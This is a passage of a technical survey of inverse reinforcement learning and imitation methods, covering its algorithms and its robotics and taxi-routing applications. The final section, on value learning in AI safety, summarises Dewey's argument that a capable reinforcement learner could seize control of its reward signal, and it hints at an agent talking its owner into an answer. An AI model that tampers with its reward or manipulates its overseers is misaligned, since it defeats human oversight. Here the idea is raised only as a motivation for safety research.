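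A learner that matches an expert also copies the expert's faults. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire pointed out that the bound applies in both directions, so the learner does almost as well as the expert but "also almost as badly". They tested this in a similar simulator with an expert who drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The expert averaged 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road per second, and Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced both figures exactly.

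Given the same expert's demonstrations, Syed and Schapire's algorithm learned to avoid collisions and stay off the grass. They had defined the features so that more of each was better, which built in the assumptions that speed is good and that collisions and driving on the grass are bad. The algorithm then looked for the policy that did best relative to the expert under the least favourable weights consistent with those signs. Even without demonstrations, it learned to drive as fast as it could without risking a collision or leaving the road. The expert demonstrated only bad driving, so the improvement came from the designers' knowledge of which features were good. A designer without that knowledge has to include each feature with both signs, and Syed and Schapire show that the algorithm then mimics the expert.

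Sometimes the learner cannot match the expert. In Christiano's example on Arbital, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, and the program cannot learn how. Collecting stars then becomes the clearest difference between the human and the program, so the method gives stars the most weight. The program may spend the game trying to collect them and finish with very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the human.

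Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, observe that most imitation methods still aim to match the expert's average behaviour, and so ignore the expert's attitude to risk. An investor who earns 5% every year has the same average return as one who earns either 0% or 10% on a coin toss, but takes less risk. Lazzati and Metelli instead match the whole distribution of returns, using policies that keep track of the reward collected so far. However, their main algorithms require the expert's reward as an input.

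### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, set out to reproduce the expert's choices themselves, without assuming that the expert has a true reward. They had in mind outdoor robots that plan the cheapest path across a map, for which engineers had been setting the costs by hand. Their program takes several maps with an example path on each. It looks for weights under which each example beats every alternative by a margin that grows with the difference between the two paths, measured for instance by how many squares the alternative visits that the teacher did not. The amount by which an example falls short of this is

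shortfall = max over paths y of [ w·f(y) + L(y) ] − w·f(example)

where f(y) adds up the features along path y, and L(y) measures how far y departs from the example. The program minimises the shortfalls plus a penalty on large weights. From one path that followed a road, it learned to follow roads in a different part of a satellite image, and from one path that kept to the trees, it learned to hide in them. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes the two common standards of success as earning the same reward as the teacher and agreeing with the teacher's choices.

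It is hard to make a planner agree with an inconsistent teacher. Ziebart and colleagues point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that there may be no reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. This happens when people make mistakes or respond to something the planner's model leaves out. Suppose a driver has two equally long routes home and takes the ring road on six evenings out of ten and the High Street on the other four. No weights can make each route better than the other. Maximum margin planning tolerates some shortfall, so it still returns an answer, but its planner will take the ring road every evening. If the driver splits the evenings equally, the two sets of examples cancel out and the penalty pushes all the weights to zero.

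Abbeel and Ng's method can match this driver by choosing a route each evening with a weighted coin toss. But with more than a few routes, many mixtures of them produce the same feature expectations, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that Abbeel and Ng give no way to choose among these mixtures.

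## Bayesian and maximum-entropy methods: the demonstrator as noisily rational

A single mistake by the demonstrator can badly distort the results of a method that assumes perfect choices. Suppose the observer wants to learn c, the penalty that the driver at the office junction assigns to the jam. Turning right onto the ring road is optimal only if c is at least 1, and turning left only if c is at most 1. If the driver turns right on nine evenings and left on the tenth, all ten choices are optimal only if c is exactly 1, which would mean that the driver doesn't care which way they go. Nine left turns and one right turn would give the same answer.

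The repair is to treat a choice as evidence about the reward instead of as a constraint on it. That takes a model of how often people choose badly, and the usual one is the Boltzmann rationality of the entropy-regularised agent, now written with α in place of 1/λ:

P(a | s) = exp(αQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(αQ(s, a′)), summing over all the actions a′ available in s

At α = 0 the person chooses at random, and as α grows the choices get closer to perfect. The two records now lead to different conclusions about c. With α = 2, nine right turns in ten imply that turning right is worth (log 9)/2, or about 1.1, more than turning left, which puts c at about 3.7. One right turn in ten would put c at −1.7, which would mean the driver likes being in the jam.

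### Bayesian IRL

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir used this choice model to calculate a probability for every possible reward function, where earlier methods had picked one. The observer starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over rewards before seeing any behaviour. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed choices:

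P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R)

Each factor uses the Q-values of an agent that acts optimally from the next step on, so the model allows for a mistake in the current action but not in later ones. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the expert follows a fixed policy and isn't exploring. A driver who tries the High Street once to see how bad it is would break that assumption.

Suppose there are only two candidate rewards, equally likely at the start. Under the first, turning right has a Q-value of 1 and turning left 0, and under the second these values are swapped. With α = 2, each right turn multiplies the odds in favour of the first reward by e², or about 7.4, and each left turn divides them by the same amount.

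| Choices seen | Odds for the first reward | Belief in the first reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One right | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| Three right | 403 to 1 | 99.8% |
| Two right, one left | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |

An observer who assumed that the driver always chose perfectly would have rejected the second reward after one evening and had no candidate rewards left after the driver's first left turn.

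An engineer can put what they know about the rewards into the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for someone who knows nothing, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior if most states probably have negligible rewards, and a prior with peaks at both extremes if a few states are goals. For adventure games, where an agent searches a dungeon for treasure, they used a prior that links the rewards of similar states. For example, whether a door is locked no longer matters once the agent has the treasure. This prior recovered the rewards more accurately than the generic ones.

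They also present Ng and Russell's algorithm as a special case that returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. The logarithm of a Laplacian prior is, apart from a constant, a negative multiple of the sum of absolute rewards, which is Ng and Russell's L1 penalty. The rest of Ng and Russell's objective matches less closely, because the Boltzmann probability of an action levels off once the action is clearly the best, whereas their objective keeps rising as the action's margin over the alternatives widens. Ramachandran and Amir recommend averaging over the posterior (the updated distribution) instead of taking its highest point, because the posterior usually has several peaks.

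Nobody can calculate that average exactly except in tiny problems, so they estimate it by sampling. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk over a grid of reward functions:

1. Start from a random reward and find its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward, with one entry slightly changed.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal for it. If not, update the policy, which usually takes only a few steps.
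4. Move to the new reward with probability min(1, new posterior / old posterior), and otherwise stay put.
5. Repeat from step 2, and average the rewards visited.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior, the walk converges in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of states. The proof requires the maximum reward to shrink as the number of states grows. They call this harmless because one can scale the rewards back up afterwards. But with the same α, smaller rewards also make every choice look more random, so the guarantee covers only cases where all the demonstrations together shift the odds between reward functions by a limited factor.

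Ramachandran and Amir tested Bayesian IRL on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, using deliberately imperfect experts. One was a learning agent that they stopped before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned slightly too few steps ahead. Bayesian IRL came substantially closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less value. The short-sighted planner's errors weren't random, although they were probably small.

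The computation required for planning limited Bayesian IRL for years. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noted that researchers had demonstrated it only in fairly simple environments. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation with a sampler that proposes Q-values and then works out the corresponding reward. This is faster because calculating Q-values from a reward requires solving a planning problem, while calculating the reward from Q-values takes one application of Bellman's equation. Their sampler also handles continuous states.

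### Acting on an uncertain reward

A machine with a distribution over rewards still has to choose one policy. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the highest expected value is the optimal policy for the average reward. The proof is short. For a fixed policy π, the value of a state is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend only on the policy and the transition probabilities, so

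E[V(s)] = E[w(s, π)·R] = w(s, π)·E[R]

For example, suppose the driver's penalty for the jam is equally likely to be 0 or 4. Turning left is then worth 7.70 or 6.08, which averages 6.89, the same as its value to a driver with a penalty of 2. Turning right is worth 7.29 whatever the penalty, so the machine should turn right.

The average doesn't show how widely the possible rewards vary, though. Suppose staying put is worth 0.5, and going through a door is worth 2 with 99% probability and −100 with 1% probability. The average for the door is 0.98, so the machine goes through it. A designer who wants more caution needs the whole distribution, and Bajgar and colleagues write that its uses include finding safe policies and deciding which data to collect next. The theorem also compares only fixed policies, so it leaves out the option of learning more about the reward before going through the door.

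### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart and colleagues kept Abbeel and Ng's feature matching and applied a principle from statistics to decide which mixture of policies to use. Among all the distributions that fit the data, they chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out. This distribution favours some paths over others only as far as the features require. Gleave and Toyer mention a second justification, that this choice minimises the expected prediction penalty when an adversary may pick the true distribution from those that fit.

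Write ζ for a path, f(ζ) for its feature totals and f̃ for the average totals in the demonstrations. The problem is to

maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1

The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each constraint, here θ for the features and μ for the total probability, and sets the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero:

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + μ = 0

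Solving for P(ζ) gives

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(ζ)) over all paths. Since θ·f(ζ) is a weighted sum of features along the path, one can read θ as reward weights. A path's probability then rises exponentially with its total reward, and two paths with equal rewards are equally likely. Reward enters only through this reading, as the derivation doesn't require anyone to be maximising anything. Gleave and Toyer call the reading "(somewhat) justified", because the resulting policy obeys a softened version of Bellman's equation.

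The weights that satisfy the constraints are also those that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log probability of a demonstration is θ·f̃ − log Z(θ), and its gradient is

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ | θ) f(ζ)

or demonstrated features minus expected features. If the demonstrations contain more motorway driving than the model predicts, the program raises the weight on motorways. Consider the driver who takes the ring road on six evenings out of ten when both routes are equally long. With one feature, for using the ring road, and a starting weight of 0, the model predicts 50% and the gradient is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The weight rises until it reaches log 1.5, about 0.41, where the model predicts 60%.

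Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies when the features match. The method returns a single set of weights and a distribution over paths. Gammelli and colleagues introduce it as finding a distribution over reward functions, but that describes Bayesian IRL.

### Choosing a path or choosing a turn

Both methods use an exponential, but Ramachandran and Amir apply it to each action and Ziebart and colleagues apply it to whole paths. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the difference with a small example in which three equally good paths lead from A to B. Paths 1 and 2 share a road out of A and divide later, while path 3 leaves A on its own road.

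| Model | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability by path | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Probability by action | 25% | 25% | 50% |

In the action-level model, drivers at A see two equally good roads, and half take each. Those on the shared road then split again between paths 1 and 2, which can make a worse route more popular than a better one. If paths 1 and 2 each have a reward 0.3 higher than path 3 and α is 1, the action-level model gives path 3 a probability of 43% and the others 29% each. The path-level model gives path 3 a probability of 27% and the others 36% each. An observer who uses the wrong model would infer the wrong rewards from the traffic.

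The path-level model is odd too, because its predictions depend on how the map divides routes into paths. If path 1 splits around a traffic island, there are four paths, and the model predicts that three-quarters of drivers will take the shared road. Neither model is obviously right about people, although the path-level one predicted the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers somewhat better.

Listing every path is impossible on a real map, so the program works with states. A backward pass from the destination gives each state a number, Z. The destination's Z is 1. To find the Z of any other state, the program adds up the Z values of the states its exits lead to, then multiplies the sum by the exponential of the state's own reward. When all rewards are 0, Z counts the paths to the destination. In the example, the fork between paths 1 and 2 gets 2 and A gets 3, so two-thirds of drivers take the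 shared road. A forward pass then applies these probabilities from the start to find the expected number of visits to each state, which gives the expected features.

### When actions have uncertain results

The derivation above assumes that an action always has the same result. For environments where results are partly random, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each path's weight by the probability of its random outcomes. They described this as an approximation for cases where chance has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer show that in other cases it can make the agent appear risk-seeking, because the model treats random outcomes as something the agent can partly choose.

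The drive home shows how large the error can be. With a jam penalty of 4, the High Street is worth 8.1 if clear and 4.05 if jammed, with even odds, and the ring road is worth 7.29. The formula gives these three paths weights of ½e^8.1, ½e^4.05 and e^7.29, so it predicts that the driver will turn left onto the High Street 53% of the time. It also implies that 98% of drivers who turn left avoid the jam, when only half do. If the driver compares average values instead, with α at 1, the predicted chance of a left turn is 23%.

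**Maximum causal entropy IRL**, which Ziebart introduced in 2010, fixes this by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices. The agent picks an action with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where Q averages over chance outcomes and V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a) replaces the maximum in Bellman's equation. In the three-path example, the fork now has a value of log 2 because it offers two options, so choosing one turn at a time still gives each path a probability of one third. When each action has only one possible result, the causal method reduces to the original one. The causal method returns both reward weights and a policy.

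### Neural networks and adversarial methods

Later researchers kept the exponential model but replaced the hand-chosen features and the exact planning. **Deep IRL** replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network that maps each state's description to a reward (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015, *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The gradient for a state's reward is the number of demonstrated visits minus the number of expected visits, and standard backpropagation uses it to train the network. A planner can then use the resulting reward map. On toy problems where 30% of the demonstrated actions were random, the method matched the best existing methods on one benchmark and beat them on another, whose reward depended on complicated combinations of features. It still needed a known model of the environment, and the original feature-matching argument no longer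 holds when the reward is non-linear.

**Guided cost learning**, introduced by Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), removes the need for that model. It estimates Z from sampled movements and trains the sampler to concentrate on those with a low cost, where cost is the negative of reward. The method returns both a cost function and a controller. They tested it on a real robot with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. The robot put a plate in a rack every time, both with the returned controller and with a new one optimised from the learned cost, whereas a cost they wrote by hand had cracked a plate. When the robot had to pour almonds into a cup in new positions, the returned controller succeeded 84.7% of the time, but reusing the learned cost worked only 34% of the time. They pointed out that one can keep the policy and discard the cost. Doing so keeps the higher success rate but gives up the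 usual reason for preferring IRL to cloning.

**Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL)** imitates the expert without first learning a reward. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) proved that maximum causal entropy IRL with no restriction on the reward, followed by reinforcement learning, yields a policy that visits each combination of state and action as often as the expert does. They then pursued that match directly by training a classifier to tell the expert's actions from the learner's, while training the learner to fool it. In nine simulated control tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. It equalled the expert at making a humanoid figure walk, while behavioral cloning reached at most 60% of the expert's performance on that task. However, cloning needed fewer demonstrations on a simple reaching task, and GAIL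 needed about as much practice in the simulator as it took to train the expert on the true reward.

GAIL's classifier is not useful as a reward after training. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out that once the learner matches the expert, the classifier can't tell them apart and outputs 0.5 for every state and action. In *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) showed that if the classifier is given the probability that the learner produces each movement, it has to learn the cost to tell the learner from the expert, and the procedure becomes equivalent to guided cost learning. Fu and colleagues turned this into **adversarial IRL**, the method described earlier, by classifying single actions instead of whole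 movements. It imitated about as well as GAIL, and did much better when they changed the environment and retrained the policy on the learned reward.

| Method | What it returns | Use of the reward in a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL | A distribution over rewards | Yes, with the remaining uncertainty attached |
| Maximum entropy and maximum causal entropy | One set of reward weights and a policy | Yes, if the features still apply |
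| Deep IRL | A reward network | Yes, for states described in the same way |
| Guided cost learning | A cost and a controller | Worked for plates, mostly failed for pouring |
| GAIL | A policy | None |
| Adversarial IRL | A reward and a policy | Yes, under strict conditions on the reward and the environment |

### What α asserts

In all the methods here that infer a reward, the exponential is an empirical assumption that people err at random, and less often when an error would lose them more reward. With two options and α at 2, a person picks the worse one about 12% of the time if it gives 1 unit less reward, and about once in 400 choices if it gives 3 units less. Some methods fix α, usually at 1, without writing it down. The size of the rewards then determines how often people err, because doubling every reward and halving α leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged.

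Observers usually can't infer α from the behaviour, because they would need to know the rewards to tell how bad the errors were. The driver who turns right nine times in ten has a jam penalty of about 6.4 if α is 1, 3.7 if it is 2 and 2.1 if it is 5, and all three combinations fit the ten evenings equally well. The difference hardly matters for a robot that only has to drive home by the usual route, but it matters a good deal to someone deciding how much the driver would pay to avoid a jam.

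A different error model can replace the exponential. Bajgar and colleagues mention demonstrators who are rational apart from occasional lapses, and others with specific kinds of irrationality. Each changes only the likelihood in Bayes' rule. But someone has to choose the model, and the exponential does badly with errors that repeat. Suppose the driver prefers the ring road but wrongly believes it is closed, and so turns left every evening. The observer would treat each left turn as new evidence, and in the two-reward example would be 99.8% sure after three evenings that the driver prefers the High Street.

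## Robots, cars and taxi routes: what the applications showed

Between about 2006 and 2010, researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon taught a helicopter to perform aerobatics, a four-legged robot to cross rough ground and an off-road vehicle to choose its own route across country. They also predicted the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. All four projects started from demonstrations and worked, but they relied on an inferred reward to very different degrees, with the helicopter project relying on it least.

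### Helicopter aerobatics

In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) reported the first autonomous low-speed flips and rolls, along with funnels, which are fast sideways circles with the helicopter pitched steeply. They specified the target path for each manoeuvre by hand and learned a model of the helicopter's dynamics from a human pilot's flights. Their reward had 24 features, all squares of quantities such as the distance from the target path, the size of the control inputs and the change in those inputs from one moment to the next.

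To find the weights, the researchers ran Abbeel and Ng's IRL loop on a recording of the pilot, but the weights it produced in successive rounds were "often unsafe to fly on the helicopter". The loop only has to produce one good policy, and the others could crash a real helicopter. So the researchers chose the weights themselves, adjusting the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot. They took about an hour to find weights that could keep the helicopter flipping in a simulator. On the real helicopter the controls oscillated, which the pilot's never did, so they raised the penalty on changes in the inputs. They described this as following the philosophy of IRL without its strict formulation.

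The full airshows came later and used IRL even less. For Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, an expert pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and they kept the best five or so. (Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly* names the pilot as Garett Oku.) No flight was perfect, but the pilot erred differently each time, so the recordings together contained good evidence of the flight he had intended. Averaging them second by second would not have recovered it, because his pace varied and the average of several flights may be one that no helicopter can fly. They instead modelled each recorded moment as

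recorded state = intended state at the matching moment + drift + noise

and alternated between two steps. The first stretches or compresses each recording in time to line it up with the current estimate of the intended flight. The second re-estimates the intended flight from the aligned recordings, subject to a model of how the helicopter moves. They also put in some advice of the kind that a novice pilot gets, for example that a flip should stay in one place.

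The other large improvement was in the dynamics model. A crude model, fitted to 20 minutes of flying, mispredicted vertical acceleration by up to 3g during some manoeuvres, mainly because it treated the helicopter as a rigid body and ignored the air moving around it. Once the researchers had aligned the demonstrations in time, they could fit a separate model for each moment of the manoeuvre, giving the most weight to data from within a second or two of it.

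The reward therefore had little purpose except to penalise departures from the intended flight. Abbeel and colleagues chose this penalty by hand and found that a fairly wide range of reward functions worked, probably because the target was so close to something the helicopter could fly. They list IRL as related work that extracts a reward "rather than a trajectory". Their target specifies a flight without the reasons for preferring it, although one could argue that it is itself a kind of learned reward, and they title that part of the paper "Learning a Reward Function from Multiple Demonstrations". For a manoeuvre called chaos, in which the helicopter flips while spinning rapidly, they started from demonstrations of ordinary flips, then redesigned the controller and chose a spin rate of 320 degrees per second themselves.

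On its first attempt at one airshow, the helicopter strayed from the target by 3.29 metres (root mean square), and by 1.75 metres after its own flight data was added to the dynamics model. In rolls, its position varied about half as much as under the 2006 approach, but both the target and the dynamics model had changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The tic-toc, in which the helicopter swings like an upside-down pendulum, is better evidence of the learned target's contribution, because every attempt with a hand-written target had failed and the learned one worked on the first flight. The pilot agreed that the helicopter flew better than he had. Nobody compared its reward with his, but the comparison wasn't needed for this purpose.

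### A robot that learned where to step

Inferred weights mattered much more for the walking robot. LittleDog, built by Boston Dynamics, has four legs and 12 motors, and even an expert would struggle to specify a good set of footsteps across a stretch of rough ground. In *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion*, Kolter, Abbeel and Ng therefore split the task between a planner that chooses a path for the body and another that chooses footsteps along it. They demonstrated one body path across a practice terrain, then made 20 corrections, marking where the foot should have gone when the robot had stepped badly. The demonstration and corrections together took about ten minutes.

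They supplied the features by hand. These included the slope and roughness of the ground around each foot, the foot's distance from its desired position, and the size of the triangle formed by the three feet on the ground. The planner also ruled out steps that the legs could not reach. What the robot learned was one set of weights for both planners. Each corrected footstep contributes a constraint on them:

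w·φ(marked foothold) ≥ w·φ(any other reachable foothold) + 1 − slack

The slack allows for imperfect advice but is penalized. Under a similar constraint, the body path's total reward should exceed every other path's. The reward for a body position comes from the features of the ground near the robot's feet. A footstep correction is unusually direct evidence for IRL because it compares the rewards of two footholds without any assumption about what the robot will do next.

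Kolter and colleagues then timed the robot on the practice terrain and on a much harder one that it had not trained on.

| Advice used | Practice terrain | Test terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Path and footsteps | 31.03 s | 35.25 s |
| Footsteps only | 33.46 s | 45.70 s |
| Path only | Fell | Fell |
| None | 40.25 s | Fell |

This is good evidence that learning the weights helped, and that they carried over to new ground. Before this project, the same researchers had spent several weeks tuning a controller by hand, and none of their attempts did significantly better than ten minutes of advice. In the third row, however, the robot learned from the path alone and fell on terrain that it could cross with no learning. Presumably one body path reveals so little about footholds that the weights on them came out badly wrong.

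Learned weights were also only part of what made the robot walk well. *The Stanford LittleDog* (Kolter and Ng, 2010) describes a later version of the system and names rapid recovery and replanning as a central theme alongside learning.

The researchers could not compare the learned weights with a true reward, since LittleDog's terrain doesn't come with one. They did know the reward in a separate test on a simulated grid of 100 rooms, but they measured how much worse the learner's routes were than the best ones, not how close its weights were to the true weights. It probably helped that the people giving the advice had also chosen the features. They were unlikely to base a correction on something the features left out, and if they had, they would have noticed and added it.

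### Driving off road

Crusher, an off-road vehicle developed at Carnegie Mellon, had to cross steep slopes, ditches and dense vegetation. In *Learning for Autonomous Navigation*, Bagnell, Bradley and colleagues (2010) define its task as travelling safely between two points in the least time, through waypoints 0.2 to 2 kilometres apart. Crusher used a map that gave each patch of ground a cost, and planned the path with the lowest total cost. Setting those costs was the hard part. An engineer had to decide, for instance, how far Crusher should push through dense vegetation to avoid a small ditch.

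Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, learned these costs by extending the maximum margin planning of Ratliff and colleagues to costs that are not weighted sums of features. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Plan the cheapest path under the current costs, after making ground away from the example path a little cheaper so that the example has to win by a margin.
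2. Mark the ground on the planned path as too cheap and the ground on the example path as too expensive.
3. Fit a function h of the terrain features to these marks.
4. Multiply the cost of each patch by exp(ηh), where η sets the size of the step.

If the planner keeps cutting through bushes that the expert drives around, the algorithm raises the penalty for bushes. If the planner's path and the expert's path cross the same amount of grass, the adjustments cancel and the penalty for grass doesn't change.

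For one set of demonstrations, experts drew routes on maps made from satellite images and aerial surveys. For the other, which used the vehicle's own cameras and laser scanners, three safety operators drove it by remote control at various times over several months, covering about three kilometres in total. Engineers supplied the features, such as the height of objects and the density of whatever stood at wheel level. The planner already had the vehicle's limits built in.

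On a site of about 60 square kilometres, the learned aerial map predicted the routes of a colleague who had not worked directly on either map with 23% less error than the hand-engineered map, by the researchers' measure. Learned maps then guided Crusher through more than 600 kilometres of autonomous driving in field tests that the sponsor monitored. On two courses, Silver and colleagues ran the vehicle with each kind of map and added up the cost of the ground it crossed, as estimated from its onboard sensor data.

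| Course and map | Distance | Average speed | Total cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, learned | 6.63 km | 2.59 m/s | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| First, engineered | 6.49 km | 2.38 m/s | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| Second, learned | 6.01 km | 2.32 m/s | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| Second, engineered | 5.81 km | 2.23 m/s | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| Second, no map | 6.19 km | 1.65 m/s | 26,693 | 224.9 |

Crusher took slightly longer routes over easier ground when it used the learned map. Engineers had written a separate function by hand to compute the onboard costs in these trials, so the learned map did well by a standard that was not used to train it. This check was more independent than any in the other three projects, but it tested only where the vehicle drove, not the learned costs themselves.

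The method saved a lot of work. On a small site, the learned map took an expert 12 minutes and was more accurate than the engineered map, which took an hour. For the onboard sensors, engineers had made 145 changes to the structure of the cost function and over 300 to its parameters in about three years. A few hours of demonstrations replaced that work.

Silver and colleagues also tested the algorithm on perfect example paths generated from a known cost function. The more paths the algorithm trained on, the better it predicted new ones. Human examples were harder to learn from, in ways that the usual assumption of random noise doesn't capture well. The experts often took slightly longer routes than any cost function could justify, for instance by giving obstacles an inconsistently wide berth. On uniform grass, an unnecessarily long path is never the lowest-cost one unless grass has zero cost.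 The algorithm therefore kept lowering the cost of grass, which spoiled what it had learned from other examples. Giving the two sets of marks in step 2 equal total weight largely fixed this. The correction made little difference on the perfect paths but a significant one on the human paths. Treating each example as a narrow corridor containing the best path also helped, though a wide corridor discarded useful information.

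Another problem was that drivers sometimes lacked information when they chose a route. In one recording, an operator drives straight ahead, sees a cul-de-sac, and turns. When a program processes the recording from the start, the driver appears to have passed up an open route for no reason. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a cost function to each recording and discarded the moments that fitted it exceptionally badly. Dropping about 10% of one recording slightly improved predictions on new ones. This method works if the driver is mostly consistent and the misleading moments are few. It would not catch a false belief that lasted the whole run, like that of the driver who thinks the ring road is closed, because no moment would stand out.

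### The taxi study

The inferred reward mattered more in the Pittsburgh study than in the robot work, because the study's purpose was to model what the drivers wanted. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that 25 Yellow Cab drivers carried GPS loggers for 12 weeks and covered over 100,000 miles in more than 3,000 hours. *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper by the same researchers (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), adds that the drivers had between one month and 40 years of experience, with a median of nine years, and had all lived in the area for at least 15 years.

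The researchers fitted the GPS readings to a road network of over 300,000 segments and 900,000 possible moves between them, then split the record into about 13,000 trips wherever a taxi had stopped for long enough. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too circular. They trained the model on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403. In this MDP, each state is a road segment, each move always leads to the same next segment, and the destination ends the trip. The researchers described each route by 22 features, which counted its miles by road type, speed category and number of lanes, and the number of times it went straight on or made each kind of turn. The model learned one set of weights for all 25 drivers.

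For each test trip, the model received the start and the destination and had to predict the route between them.

| Method | Route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by road speed | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-level exponential model | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Cheapest route under that model's weights | 77.74% | 50.75% |
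| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The maximum-entropy model beat the fastest-route rule by 6.4 percentage points. An older exponential model, when used to find the lowest-cost route, beat the same rule by 5.4 points, so most of the gain came from learning the costs at all and about one point came from the new method. The fastest-route rule was also a fairly weak baseline, because it assigned each road a speed by category and added no penalty for turns.

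The learned weights may describe the drivers' tastes, or they may only reflect a wish to save time. The researchers converted them into seconds by assuming a speed of 65 miles per hour on interstates, and listed the seconds added by each kind of turn and by a mile of each type of road. Every road segment adds another 1.4 seconds, so a route with 20 more segments than another has to save 28 seconds elsewhere. These penalties could come from travel time alone, because turning left across traffic and driving through many short blocks are both slow. A driver who cared only about speed would avoid both, and the model would assign a penalty to turns. The paper calls recovering the exact weights "an ill-posed problem", and nobody checked them against anything except the routes. The researchers did ask the drivers what influenced their choices, and accidents, construction and the time of day ranked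 highest. They sensibly used the answers to choose features for the companion paper's model, but didn't use them to test the weights.

That second model accounted for the time of day, the day of the week and live traffic reports, and it matched 82.6% of route distance, against 72.5% for the fastest-route rule. It also correctly predicted 93.2% of 55,725 decisions at junctions, compared with 86.2% for the best method based on past turns. After a fifth of a trip, its prediction of the unknown destination was off by an average of 5.8 kilometres, compared with 7.3 for the best alternative. This advantage had disappeared by the time the trip was 80% complete.

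Some of the improvement in route matching may not come from a better account of drivers' preferences. The second model trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20%, and it had an extra feature for each road segment to capture whatever else made that segment attractive. Such a feature can show that taxi drivers favor a certain street, but not why. It is useful in Pittsburgh but would not help in another city, whereas a weight on road type might.

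It is also unclear whose preferences a single set of weights describes. In a survey for the companion paper, 21 students who drove regularly in the city chose among seven routes between two familiar places, under six conditions such as rush hour and fresh snow. No route got more than eight votes under any condition, and only six students kept the same route under all six. Nine disliked exploring unfamiliar areas and eight liked it. The taxi drivers may well have agreed more than the students did, but if they were split on some question, the shared weights would make the group look nearly indifferent to it.

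Ziebart and colleagues wanted to build navigation devices that recommend good routes. They found the quality of a recommendation difficult to assess, so they tested predictions instead. But a model that perfectly predicts a driver's choices would also recommend the bad ones, such as a habitual detour. To guard against this, they used data from taxi drivers, whom they expected to choose more efficient routes than ordinary motorists. Much as in Syed and Schapire's experiment with the bad driver, the researchers had to decide what good driving was before the algorithm received any data, in this case by choosing which drivers it would learn from.

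## Value learning as a named problem in safety research, 2011–2016

AI safety researchers defined value learning before they connected it with IRL. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argued that a reinforcement learning agent rewarded for doing useful things has the goal of receiving rewards, and that a sufficiently capable agent could get more of them by seizing control of the reward signal. Dewey instead proposed a "value learner", an agent that maximises a utility function it doesn't know at first and treats its experience as evidence about what that function is.

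A utility function here gives a number to a whole history of actions and observations. (A discounted sum of rewards is one example.) Dewey's agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σ_h P(h | past, a) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h)

The outer sum covers every history h that could follow the action, and the inner sum covers a pool of candidate utility functions. For each history, the agent works out how probable each candidate would be given everything in that history, and uses those probabilities to take a weighted average of the candidates' scores. It then weights this average by the probability of the history.

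Because h includes things the agent has not yet observed, the formula can make it worthwhile to find out more. In the earlier example, staying put is worth 0.5, and going through a door is worth 2 with 99% probability and −100 with 1% probability. Suppose an owner knows which value is correct for the door and answers honestly unless someone talks them into an answer.

| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
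| Stay | 0.5 |
| Go through at once | 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.98 |
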